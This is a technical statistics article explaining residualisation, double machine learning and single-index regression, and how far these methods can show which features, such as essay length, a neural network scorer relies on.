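# Residualising nuisance covariates before supervised projection as a test of which features a neural network relies on

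## What the procedure does and what it is asked to show

Residualising followed by supervised projection is a two-step statistical procedure for finding which of many measured features are associated with an outcome, after accounting for variables that are not under study. The first step, residualising, subtracts from a variable the part that other variables predict. The second step, supervised projection, combines the features into one weighted sum, with the weights chosen so that the sum tracks the outcome.

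Statisticians developed both steps to study the world, for instance how a mixture of chemicals in a mother's blood relates to her baby's weight. People who study neural networks instead want to know which features of the input a trained network relies on. The network computes its output using a very large number of fitted values, and nobody can tell from those values which features matter. This makes it tempting to run the procedure on the network's inputs and treat the resulting weights as a list of the features it relies on.

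### An essay scorer that may be counting words

Suppose developers have trained a network to mark school essays from 1 to 6, using essays that human raters had already marked. The developers want it to respond to quality but suspect that it responds to length.

A network trained to reproduce human essay scores could do fairly well by counting words. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between word count and human score in 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 (1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 that they have no tendency to agree). *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.71 for the same collection of essays. Older scoring programs did rely on length. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*,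 describe a study in which people tried to trick one of these programs. The most successful attempt, an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, received the highest possible mark from the program and the lowest from the human reader. Reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during its training, may have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among those that human annotators prefer, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality.

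But length may also look important when it isn't. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet average scores were nearly the same for three answer sheets with about 230 characters per answer (0.875) and three others with about 520 (0.868). Within a question, the answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better, but this link between length and quality disappears across writers with different habits.

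This is confounding, where a third variable affects two others and makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Covering a topic more completely makes an essay longer and raises its mark, so length and mark are correlated even if no rater cares about length.

The features of interest, X, are those whose use by the network is in question, here word count and perhaps the number of paragraphs and the average sentence length. The nuisance covariates, C, are the variables whose influence the analyst wants to remove, here measures of quality such as the number of rubric points an essay covers. The school cares about quality, which is a nuisance here only because the question is about length. The outcome, Y, is the mark the human raters gave, and f is the mark the network gives. The concern is that X appears to matter only because it is correlated with C.

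### The two steps

Eight invented essays can illustrate the procedure. The raters score them on rubric points alone, plus or minus half a mark of noise, and ignore length.

| Essay | Rubric points (C) | Words (X) | Human mark (Y) | Words minus average for that C | Mark minus average for that C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 250 | 2 | −50 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 250 | 3 | −50 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 350 | 2 | +50 | −0.5 |
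| 4 | 2 | 350 | 3 | +50 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 450 | 4 | −50 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 450 | 5 | −50 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 550 | 4 | +50 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 550 | 5 | +50 | +0.5 |

Among essays of equal completeness, the longer ones do no better, although the overall correlation of 0.80 between words and marks looks like a strong preference for long essays. To account for completeness, the analyst computes conditional means, which are the averages of a variable among cases that share a value of C. Essays with two rubric points average 300 words and a mark of 2.5, and essays with four average 500 words and a mark of 4.5. Subtracting these averages gives the last two columns, which have a correlation of exactly zero.

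In symbols, with E[X | C] for the conditional mean of X given C, the residualised pair is

X̃ = X − E[X | C]  and  Ỹ = Y − E[Y | C].

With only one feature of interest the work is nearly done at this point. With many, the projection step looks for weights β₁, …, βₚ such that the sum

β₁X̃₁ + β₂X̃₂ + … + βₚX̃ₚ

tracks Ỹ as closely as possible. In the simplest version "tracks" means "has the highest correlation with". Other versions, single-index models among them, let the outcome follow the sum along an unknown curve. Only the proportions among the weights matter for the correlation, since doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. A large weight on word count and a weight near zero on paragraphs would suggest that, at equal quality, word count goes with the mark and paragraphing adds nothing to it.

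Hsiao, Chang and Nabi (2026), in *Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Multiple Continuous Exposures*, give the residualised pair in this form as one of three ways to summarise the effect of many chemical exposures at once. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) explains the simpler case of a single exposure, in which the analyst removes the influence of the confounders from both the exposure and the outcome, then regresses the outcome residuals on the exposure residuals. A theorem about linear regression, since extended to more flexible settings, justifies the subtraction.

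Related procedures are already in use on AI systems, sometimes with the roles reversed. Rangel and Davalos treated length as the nuisance and tested whether language models' marks agree with human marks for any other reason. Working with ranks, they removed length from both sets of marks, and the median correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.36. The remaining correlation means that the models' marks contain some information about the human marks that length doesn't. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) describes subtracting a predictable surface component from evaluation scores as increasingly common. In its version, the analyst predicts a score s from surface features φ, such as length or word overlap, and reports s minus the prediction.

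### Three claims that sound alike

If the procedure, run on real essays, gives word count a clearly nonzero weight, someone who reports that "length matters" could mean any of three things.

| Claim | In the essay case | What it would take for the claim to be false |
|---|---|---|
| X influences Y in the world | Lengthening an essay, and changing nothing else about how it came to be, changes the mark that raters give | Y has the same distribution whatever value someone sets X to |
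| X carries information about Y in the data | Among recorded essays of equal quality, word count helps to guess the human mark | Given C and the other features, Y is statistically independent of X |
| The model f uses X | Changing the word count and no other input changes the network's output | f is a function of the other inputs alone |

The right-hand column follows the definitions of the causal, conditional statistical and functional nulls in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026). Reliance is the claim in the last row. A network f relies on a feature if there are two inputs x and x′ that differ only in that feature and f(x) ≠ f(x′). The largest difference between f(x) and f(x′) across all such pairs measures how much the output can depend on the feature. This definition does not involve Y or any dataset, so an untrained network with random weights will normally rely on word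 count, whatever human raters do.

Confounding threatens the influence claim most directly. In the table of eight essays, those of 550 words average a mark of 4.5. If a teacher made every pupil write 550 words while covering the same points as before, the overall average would stay at 3.5, because these raters ignore length. Hsiao and colleagues write the first average as E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases that happen to have X = x, and the second as E[Yˣ], the average outcome if someone set X to x for everybody. Their method aims to estimate E[Yˣ].

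A network's developers may not care about that difference, and ordinary training takes no account of it. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a feature can predict an outcome equally well whether it causes the outcome, is caused by it, or merely shares a cause with it, and models are generally not built to distinguish these cases. The documentation for *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, warns that a feature's importance for prediction does not imply a causal effect on the outcome.

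A variable can also influence an outcome without adding information about it once other variables are known. If longer essays have room for more examples, and raters reward only examples, then length influences the mark. But word count does not help predict the mark once the number of examples is known. Raskutti and colleagues use the same chain, in which a middle variable carries the whole effect, to show that conditional independence does not rule out a cause.

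It is just as easy to confuse what the data contain with what a model computes. Rangel and Davalos built a scoring rule from essay length alone, using 100 human-marked essays to set the cut-offs between marks. The rule agreed with human raters better than any of the 18 open-weight language models they tested. It scored 0.688, and the best model scored 0.604, on an index that equals 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large misses heavily. This result is striking evidence about the human marks, but it provides no evidence about what the 18 models compute, because the rule was built without them.

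Correlating the network's output with a feature doesn't show whether the network relies on that feature either. A hypothetical scorer for the eight essays takes only the rubric points as input and returns 2.5 or 4.5, so it cannot rely on word count. Its output still correlates with word count at 0.89, more than the human marks do (0.80), because it lacks the raters' noise. Gao and colleagues infer a shortcut when a model's predictions correlate much more strongly with a feature than the human marks do. Such a correlation may be a sensible warning sign in practice, but it isn't reliance in the sense defined here.

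Attribution methods divide a prediction among the features that went into it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether these methods should be true to the model or to the data depends on what the user wants to know.

A more direct test of reliance is to change the feature and see whether the network's output changes. This is easy when word count is one of the numbers fed to the network, but when the network reads raw text, someone has to edit the essay to change its word count. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examines scorers' robustness to things that should not count. Padding that added nothing of substance lengthened responses by an average of 14% for one kind and 77% for another, but the scorer's average marks barely changed. Duplicating the whole response lowered them. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) made eight kinds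 of edit, such as correcting errors or shuffling sentences, and averaged the change in score that each produced. They also measured the edited essays' length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors, because an edit that changes several properties at once does not reveal which one affected the score. They note that a model may encode a feature without using it in its decisions.

Good edits are hard to make, and you have to be able to run the model on new inputs. The two-step procedure needs only an existing table of cases, which is a large part of its appeal.

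### What it would take to certify reliance

To certify that a network uses a feature, a method should give a nonzero result if and only if the network uses that feature. This is a stricter requirement than usually being right. Because real analyses use finite samples, the method also needs known false positive and false negative rates.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this into a hypothesis test about the model, with the null hypothesis that f ignores the feature. Specificity is the probability that the test does not reject the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it does reject it when the model depends on the feature. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration, so a method that works on most networks but fails on some gives no guarantee about a particular network unless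 there is reason to think that network is not one of the exceptions. A test that always concludes that the model uses the feature has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, while one that tosses a fair coin scores one half on each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some of the best-known attribution methods can do no better than such guessing when the class of models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks.

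Many methods return zero whenever a feature is irrelevant, but can also return zero for a feature that affects the output. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, adds up the slope of f along a straight path from a baseline input to the input of interest. If f does not depend on word count, every slope for that feature is zero and so is the total. But the total can also be zero for a scorer that returns 3 at 200 words, 4 at 400 words and 3 again at 600, all else equal. Between 200 and 600 words, the rise and the fall cancel, even though the score depends on length. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish the kind of irrelevance that a method targets from the kind that a zero result identifies.

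An error rate also applies only to a particular claim. The knockoff method, which compares each feature with a synthetic imitation of it, can keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level. In this method, a false discovery is a selected feature that adds no information about Y beyond the other features. This is different from selecting a feature that the network ignores, so a 5% error rate for the first kind of mistake does not apply to the second.

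Dependence is linear if every extra hundred words adds the same amount to an essay's mark, and nonlinear if, say, the mark rises up to 400 words and falls after that. Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence completely. For example, if X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y = X², the correlation is zero although X determines Y. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when extra words raise the mark of an essay that keeps to the topic and lower the mark of one that strays. In the extreme case, Y is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads and 0 otherwise, so the two coins together determine Y although neither helps to guess it alone.

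Whether a residualised projection can show which features a network relies on depends on which assumptions hold. It matters whether C adds to the outcome or interacts with X, and whether the estimated conditional means are accurate. X must also vary at each value of C, a condition called overlap. If every essay with four rubric points had exactly 500 words, the subtraction would leave no differences in length to compare among those essays. Finally, the outcome column must be connected to the network f, because the original statistical procedure uses only X, C and Y.

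## Residualising: subtracting what the nuisance covariates predict

An analyst can account for nuisance covariates in a linear regression by including them alongside the feature of interest or by subtracting their influence from the data beforehand. Both methods give the feature the same coefficient, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Udny Yule had an early version in 1907. In 1933 Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved it for time trends, which settled a dispute over whether to remove the trend from each series first or add it to the regression. Michael Lovell extended it to any set of covariates in 1963.

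### The linear case

Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Suppose a least-squares regression of Y on X and C gives

Y = a + bX + cC + r,

where r is the error left over. The theorem is that b is also the slope from regressing residualised Y on residualised X, if both residuals come from linear regressions on C.

The proof uses one property of least squares: r averages zero and is uncorrelated with both X and C. Now residualise both sides of the equation on C. The constant drops out, and so does cC, because C predicts itself perfectly. The error r stays as it was, because C has no linear relation to it. This leaves

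Ỹ = bX̃ + r.

Since X̃ is a weighted sum of X, C and a constant, r is also uncorrelated with X̃. A line whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictor is the least-squares line, so b is the slope of Ỹ on X̃. With several features of interest, the same argument applies to all their coefficients at once.

The theorem follows from the arithmetic of least squares and holds in any dataset where X is not an exact linear function of C. It does not require the true relationship to be linear or the noise to be normally distributed.

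For an example, let C and e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X = C + e and Y = 2X + 3C + noise. X then has variance 2, and its covariance with C is 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives a slope of

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 2 = 3.5.

The true coefficient is 2, and the extra 1.5 appears because X is correlated with C, which also affects Y. To residualise, we subtract from X and Y their best predictions from C. The best prediction of X is C, which leaves X̃ = e. Since Y = 5C + 2e + noise, its best prediction is 5C, which leaves Ỹ = 2e + noise. The slope of Ỹ on X̃ is 2.

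Residualising X alone would have been enough. The slope of the raw Y on e is also 2, because the 5C that remains in Y is uncorrelated with e. Residualising Y alone is an easy mistake. The slope of 2e + noise on the raw X is 2/2 = 1, because half the variance of X comes from C, which is uncorrelated with the residualised Y.

### Nuisance effects that follow a curve

Linear residualising removes only straight-line dependence on C. Marks might instead rise steeply with the first few rubric points and then level off. The partially linear model allows for this:

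Y = θX + h(C) + noise.

Here h can be any function, and the noise has mean zero at all values of X and C. Each unit of X must still add the same amount, θ, at every value of C.

Averaging both sides over cases that share a value of C gives E[Y | C] = θE[X | C] + h(C). Subtracting this from the model gives

Ỹ = θX̃ + noise,  and therefore  θ = E[X̃Ỹ] / E[X̃²].

The unknown curve h has cancelled. In 1988 the econometrician Peter Robinson turned this into an estimator. His method estimates E[X | C] and E[Y | C] in a way that lets the data determine the shape of each curve, subtracts these estimates from X and Y, and regresses the Y residuals on the X residuals. The formula fails only if X̃ is always zero, which happens when C completely determines X.

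### Estimating the two conditional means

Real analyses may have hundreds of nuisance covariates, or a nuisance that is itself a piece of text. Machine-learning methods can estimate conditional means in such cases, but never exactly. Part of their error is systematic, because they use regularisation, which pulls predictions towards something simple to avoid fitting noise.

This seriously affects some estimators of θ. One approach is to estimate h, subtract the estimate from Y, and regress the result on the raw X. In the example above, h(C) = 3C, so if the algorithm returns 3.1C, the slope becomes 2 − 0.1/2 = 1.95. The error in the slope is proportional to the error in the estimate of h.

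Residualising both variables does much better. Suppose the estimate of E[X | C] is off by δ_X(C) and the estimate of E[Y | C] by δ_Y(C). In a very large sample the slope is then

E[(X̃ − δ_X)(Ỹ − δ_Y)] / E[(X̃ − δ_X)²] = (θE[X̃²] + E[δ_X δ_Y]) / (E[X̃²] + E[δ_X²]).

Terms such as E[X̃δ_Y] are zero, because X̃ averages zero at every value of C and δ_Y depends on C alone. The two errors therefore affect the slope only when multiplied together or squared. If the algorithm predicts X as 1.1C and Y as 5.1C, the slope is 2.01/1.01, or about 1.990. If all the errors were ten times smaller, the obvious estimator would give 1.995 and this one would give 1.9999.

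Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, built a general method on this property. It is "double" because it predicts both X and Y from C. They state the property in terms of a score, an expression whose average is zero at the true θ. The score for Robinson's estimator is

(Ỹ − θX̃)X̃.

A score is Neyman orthogonal if small errors in the estimated conditional means leave its average unchanged to first order. The score behind the obvious estimator is (Y − h(C) − θX)X. An error of δ(C) in h changes its average by −E[δ(C)X], which is generally not zero when X depends on C, so this score is not orthogonal. In a simulation with random forests, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that the non-orthogonal estimator was badly biased, while the orthogonal one was approximately unbiased on the same data.

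The two regressions must be more accurate when the sample size n is larger. Even with perfect conditional means, the sampling error in the estimate of θ shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The bias from the regressions is negligible only if it shrinks faster than that. Because this bias involves products of two errors, each error only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 essays, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so the regressions can be far less accurate than the final estimate.

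The requirement on the regression for X is stricter, though. The formula also contains the squared error in the estimate of E[X | C], so for Robinson's score that error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), however accurate the regression for Y is. The error in the regression for Y can shrink more slowly if the error for X shrinks fast enough to compensate.

Using the same rows to fit the regressions and compute the residuals creates a separate problem, because a flexible method partly memorises its training data. Suppose each fitted value for Y lies a fifth of the way from the true conditional mean towards that row's own Y. Every Y residual is then a fifth too small, and a true slope of 2 is estimated as 1.6. If instead only the regression for X overfits in this way, the estimate is 2.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues use an artificial estimator of this kind to show that such a bias can be much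 larger than the sampling error, even when the fitted curve converges quickly to the truth.

The remedy is cross-fitting, in which each row's predictions come from regressions that did not use that row. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *ddml*, which describes a software package for the method, set out the procedure for the partially linear model:

1. Split the rows at random into K groups of about equal size. Five is a reasonable default.
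2. For each group, fit one regression of X on C and one of Y on C using only the other groups, then predict X and Y for the group left out.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values.
4. Regress the Y residuals on the X residuals across all rows. The slope estimates θ, and the usual regression standard errors apply.
5. Repeat with new random splits and report the median, since one split may be unrepresentative.

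*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much cross-fitting can matter in a simulation of a related problem, instrumental-variables regression. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 candidate predictors, only six of which carried any signal, and the true coefficient was zero. Without cross-fitting, an estimator that used boosted trees had an average error of 0.37, and its 95% confidence intervals essentially never contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02 and the intervals contained the true value 95.9% of the time. Both estimators had orthogonal scores, so orthogonality alone did not prevent the bias.

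The accuracy condition is hard to satisfy. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate when there are many covariates and the conditional mean has no simplifying structure, such as smoothness or dependence on only a few covariates. Theoretical guarantees for tree-based methods often don't cover the default settings people use. In data from an online labour market, reasonable choices of algorithm led to qualitatively different conclusions. Cross-fitting shows how well each regression predicts unseen rows, without extra model fitting, and an analyst should check this before interpreting the slope.

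### What the coefficient means when the slope varies

The algebra doesn't depend on where the outcome came from, so the network's output f can replace Y. But a neural network is unlikely to be partially linear. For example, if the effect of extra words depends on whether the essay keeps to the topic, there is no single θ to estimate.

The residual regression still returns a number. Averaging the product of the residuals first within each value of C and then across values gives

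β = E[Cov(X, f | C)] / E[Var(X | C)].

*Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) states that when the partially linear model is wrong, its estimator targets this same ratio and remains well-behaved.

At each value of C, the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting line there multiplied by the variance of X there. So β is an average of these slopes, weighted by how much X varies at each C. Suppose half the essays keep to the topic and half stray. In the first group the slope is +1 and the residual variance of X is 4. In the second the slope is −1 and the variance is 1. Then

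β = (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (4 + 1) = 0.6,

although the plain average of the two slopes is 0. If the essays that stray were the ones whose length varied more, with the two variances swapped, β would be −0.6. If the variances were equal, it would be 0. The network is the same in all three cases, and only the collection of essays differs. As a measure of how strongly a network relies on a feature, that is a serious defect.

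For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a title, the weight at each value of C is p(1 − p), where p is the share of essays there that have one. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, note that this weight hardly changes while p is between 25% and 75%, but is roughly ten times larger at 10% than at 1%. Where every essay has a title, or none does, there is no overlap and the weight is zero. Those essays contribute nothing to the coefficient, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing.

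The effect of X may also be curved when C is held fixed. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove that β is then a weighted average of the curve's slopes. The weights are never negative, provided E[X | C] is correct. At each value of C, they are largest where X equals its conditional mean and fall to zero towards both ends of its range. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) also describes this emphasis on values near the conditional mean. Length will therefore get a small coefficient if the network responds to it only in extremely long essays.

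Because the weights are never negative, β cannot be negative if f never falls as X rises. If f is a function of C alone, f̃ and β are both zero. A nonzero β therefore proves that f relies on X if E[X | C] is exactly right, C includes every other input that f uses, and the value is not due to sampling error. If C leaves out an input that f uses, β can include that input's effect, which is omitted variable bias.

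Vansteelandt and Dukes argue for making this ratio the target of the analysis. It equals θ when the partially linear model is correct, and otherwise it still summarises the association between feature and outcome at fixed C. However, standard errors that assume the partially linear model can be too small when the model is wrong. In their simulation, with 50 observations and a slope that varied with C, nominal 95% intervals based on that assumption contained the target only 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.9% for intervals derived without it.

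### Errors from a straight-line adjustment

All of this depends on estimating E[X | C] correctly. Linear residualising often misestimates it, which can make a network appear to rely on features it does not use.

Let C follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes f = C² and never uses X. The feature happens to follow the same curve, X = C² − 1 + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. C² is uncorrelated with C, as in the earlier example of Y = X², so subtracting the linear predictions removes nothing but averages, and X and f are as closely related afterwards as they were before:

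- Cov(X, f) = Var(C²) = 2
- Var(X) = 2 + 1 = 3 and Var(f) = 2
- correlation = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The slope of f on X is 2/3. An analyst who had "controlled for C" would report that the network relies heavily on a feature it does not use, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in this error.

Vansteelandt and Dukes explain where such errors come from. For a feature that is present or absent, they split the coefficient from a linear adjustment into two parts. One is a weighted average of the differences in outcome between cases with and without the feature. The other depends on the gap between E[X | C] and its linear approximation, and contains no information about how the feature and the outcome are related at fixed C. In the C² example, the whole coefficient of 2/3 comes from this kind of gap.

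Flexible residualising solves the problem. The true conditional mean of X given C is C² − 1, so X̃ = e. The conditional mean of f given C is f itself, so f̃ = 0 and the coefficient is zero.

An approximate solution may not be good enough, though. Suppose the algorithm recovers 90% of the curve in both regressions. The residuals are then e + 0.1(C² − 1) and 0.1(C² − 1), and the coefficient is 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02. The coefficient is small because it depends on the product of the two regressions' errors. But the correlation between the residuals is 0.14, and with 10,000 rows the standard error of the coefficient is below 0.002, so a significance test would strongly reject zero. The product is usually ignored because it is small compared with the sampling error that comes from noise in the outcome. A network's output has no noise, so here the sampling error is small compared with the bias.

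A linear adjustment can also reverse the sign of the coefficient. Let C be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let X have mean 0, 1 and 4 at these values, with variance 1/6 at each. The network returns X when C is 1 and 0 otherwise, so its output never falls as X rises with C held fixed. The best linear prediction of X is 2C − 1/3, which gives 5/3 instead of 1 at C = 1. Residualising with this prediction gives a coefficient of −3/7 (about −0.43), whereas using the correct conditional means gives +1/3.

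Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller explain this reversal. If the slope is the same everywhere, the coefficient is correct as long as the analyst has the right form for either E[X | C] or the outcome at X = 0. If the slope varies, only a correct E[X | C] guarantees non-negative weights. In the example just given, a linear model perfectly captures the network's output at X = 0, which is zero for every C, but the coefficient still has the wrong sign. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend checking whether the result changes with the form of the adjustment, as well as with the choice of covariates. Someone auditing a network therefore gains more from working on the prediction of the feature than on the prediction of the output.

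### A zero coefficient for a feature the network uses

Better regressions cannot fix the opposite error. Let X and C be independent, each with mean zero, and let f = X·C. The network plainly uses X: at C = 2 each unit of X adds 2 to the output, and at C = −2 each unit subtracts 2. Since C carries no information about X, E[X | C] = 0, and E[f | C] = C × 0 = 0. There is nothing to subtract. The residuals are X and X·C, and their average product is

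E[X × XC] = E[X²] × E[C] = 0.

The coefficient is zero even with perfect conditional means and unlimited data, because the slope at each value of C is C itself, and these slopes average to zero. The coefficient depends on where the data are centred. If C had mean 1, the same network would have a coefficient of 1.

*The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) gives a less artificial case. The feature is X = C + noise, and the outcome is Y = C + 0.15X² + noise, with C centred on zero. Y rises with X where X is positive and falls where X is negative, so the average product of the residuals is again zero. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 200 rows, a test based on that average detected the dependence no more often than its 5% false positive rate.

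To fix this, they multiply each product of residuals by a weight that depends on C before averaging. In the X·C example, a suitable weight is +1 where C is positive and −1 where it is negative. If X and C both follow bell curves with variance 1, the weighted average is 0.80 instead of 0. The analyst usually doesn't know where the sign changes, so one version of the test estimates it on part of the data and uses the rest for testing. This makes the test somewhat less able to detect the simple, one-directional effects that the unweighted test detects easily.

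Weighting by C does not help if the covariance is zero at every value of C. Suppose the scorer from the previous section, whose mark peaks at 400 words, has a mark that falls after the peak as steeply as it rose. If lengths are spread symmetrically around 400 words at every level of quality, the rise and the fall cancel within each level, and the covariance stays zero however the levels are weighted. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, trace the dependence that residual-based tests miss to these two causes, averaging over C and measuring only linear relations between the residuals. Their own test addresses the second by replacing X and Y with many nonlinear transformations of each before residualising. It still averages over C, so it can miss dependence that cancels across values of C for every pair of transformations.

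No such improvement can remove the need to assume something about the data when C is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, in this case, a test that controls its false positive rate for every possible distribution has no power to detect any form of conditional dependence. The paper proposes testing the covariance between the residuals of two flexible regressions, which assumes that both regressions estimate their conditional means accurately enough. An analyst can partly check this assumption by measuring prediction error on rows not used to fit the regressions.

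## Projecting: finding the direction that tracks the outcome

The projection step reduces many features to one weighted sum, whose weights are easy to read. Whether those weights are right depends on the curve that links the sum to the outcome, the distribution of the features, and whether one sum is enough.

### One sum and one unknown curve

The single-index model assumes that the features affect the expected outcome only through one weighted sum:

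E[Y | X] = g(βᵀX),  where βᵀX = β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ.

The sum is the index, the weights β are the index direction, and the unknown curve g is the link function. Suppose the index of an essay is its length in hundreds of words plus half its number of paragraphs. An essay of 400 words in four paragraphs and one of 500 words in two paragraphs both have an index of 6, so they have the same expected mark. The curve g converts the index into a mark, and may rise, level off or fall. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, describe the direction of β as a measure of how well one feature substitutes for another, and in this example a hundred words substitute for two paragraphs.

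Data can determine only the direction of β, meaning the ratios between the weights, and not its size. Doubling every weight and replacing g(t) with g(t/2) leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does reversing every sign and replacing g(t) with g(−t). *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski, 2016) gives the usual remedy, which is to make the squared weights add up to 1 and the first nonzero weight positive. To tell from a weight's sign whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, the analyst must also know whether g rises or falls.

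The model requires the relative effect of any two features to be the same for every essay. The slope of the expected outcome in feature j is g′(βᵀX)βⱼ, so the ratio of the slopes for features j and k is βⱼ/βₖ. If adding a hundred words has twice the effect of adding a paragraph in a weak essay, it must also have twice the effect in a strong one.

### Why a straight line can find the direction

Ordinary least squares finds the weighted sum that has the highest correlation with the outcome, treating g as a straight line. If the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions), it finds the right direction for almost any g, including curved ones. David Brillinger published this result in 1977. In 1989, Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* extended it to maximum-likelihood-type regressions in general, so these can also find the right direction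 when the assumed curve is wrong.

To outline the proof, we assume the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and we scale β so that its squared weights sum to 1. We write t for the index βᵀX.

1. Split the features into a part along β and a remainder, X = βt + R. The remainder is uncorrelated with t. Because everything is jointly Gaussian, it is also independent of t.
2. With standardised, uncorrelated features, the least-squares weights are simply the covariances E[XY]. The noise in Y averages zero at every X, so E[XY] = E[X g(t)].
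3. Substituting the split gives E[X g(t)] = β E[t g(t)] + E[R g(t)]. The last term is zero, because R is independent of t and averages zero.

The weights are therefore cβ, where c = E[t g(t)] is the covariance between the index t and the link g(t). *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (Balabdaoui and Thanei, 2016) proves the version for correlated Gaussian features, where c = Cov(t, g(t)) / Var(t). The link does not have to be smooth.

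Step 3 works without full independence as long as R averages zero at every value of t, which means the average of each feature must change linearly with the index. Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, call this condition linearity of expectation. Elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, satisfy it in every direction. They include the Gaussian and distributions with much heavier tails.

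The result also holds when there are more features than cases, if only a few of the features matter. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Neykov and colleagues prove that it can find which features have nonzero weights in a Gaussian single-index model, under a condition on how the features correlate. It needs a number of cases proportional to s log(p − s), where p is the number of features and s is the number that matter. For ten relevant features out of 1,000, this product is about 69.

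The proof does not rule out c = 0. If g(t) = t² and the index t is Gaussian with mean zero, then c = E[t³] = 0, and least squares gives every feature a weight of zero even though the outcome depends entirely on the index. For Gaussian features with Var(t) = 1, c equals the average slope of the link, E[g′(t)], by Stein's lemma. The slope of t² is 2t, which averages to zero when t has mean zero. If t had mean 1 instead, c would be 2 and least squares would find the right direction.

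A link that always rises cannot have this problem, but a nearly symmetric link makes the estimated direction less accurate in finite samples. Balabdaoui and Thanei simulated ten correlated Gaussian features with the link kt⁴ + t³/k. The estimate was accurate for small k, where the rising cubic term dominates, and less accurate for large k, where the symmetric quartic term dominates.

### Features that do not follow a bell curve

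Few features of an essay are Gaussian. Word counts have a long right tail, paragraph counts are whole numbers, and the presence of a title is binary.

To see how much this matters, let Y = (X₁ + 2X₂)³, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and both have the same symmetric distribution. The true ratio of the weights is 2. Expanding the cube and writing κ for E[X⁴] gives

Cov(X₁, Y) = κ + 12  and  Cov(X₂, Y) = 8κ + 6.

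These covariances are the least-squares weights, and κ depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of each feature | κ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 1.48 |
| Two-sided exponential (heavy tails) | 6 | 18 | 54 | 3 |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 1 | 13 | 14 | 1.08 |

The function is the same in every row, and more data would not bring any of the wrong ratios closer to 2.

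In the last row the trouble lies deeper than least squares. When X₁ and X₂ are each +1 or −1, their squares are 1 and their cubes equal the features themselves, so

(X₁ + 2X₂)³ = X₁³ + 6X₁²X₂ + 12X₁X₂² + 8X₂³ = 13X₁ + 14X₂.

The cube and the straight-line formula agree on every case that can occur. The index X₁ + 5X₂ also fits perfectly, with a rising curve that takes the values −27, −1, 1 and 27 at −6, −4, 4 and 6. Any positive weights with more on X₂ than on X₁ fit perfectly with some rising curve, so the data do not identify the direction. Balabdaoui and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that X has a positive density throughout a convex region, with no gaps, and that the link rises somewhere.

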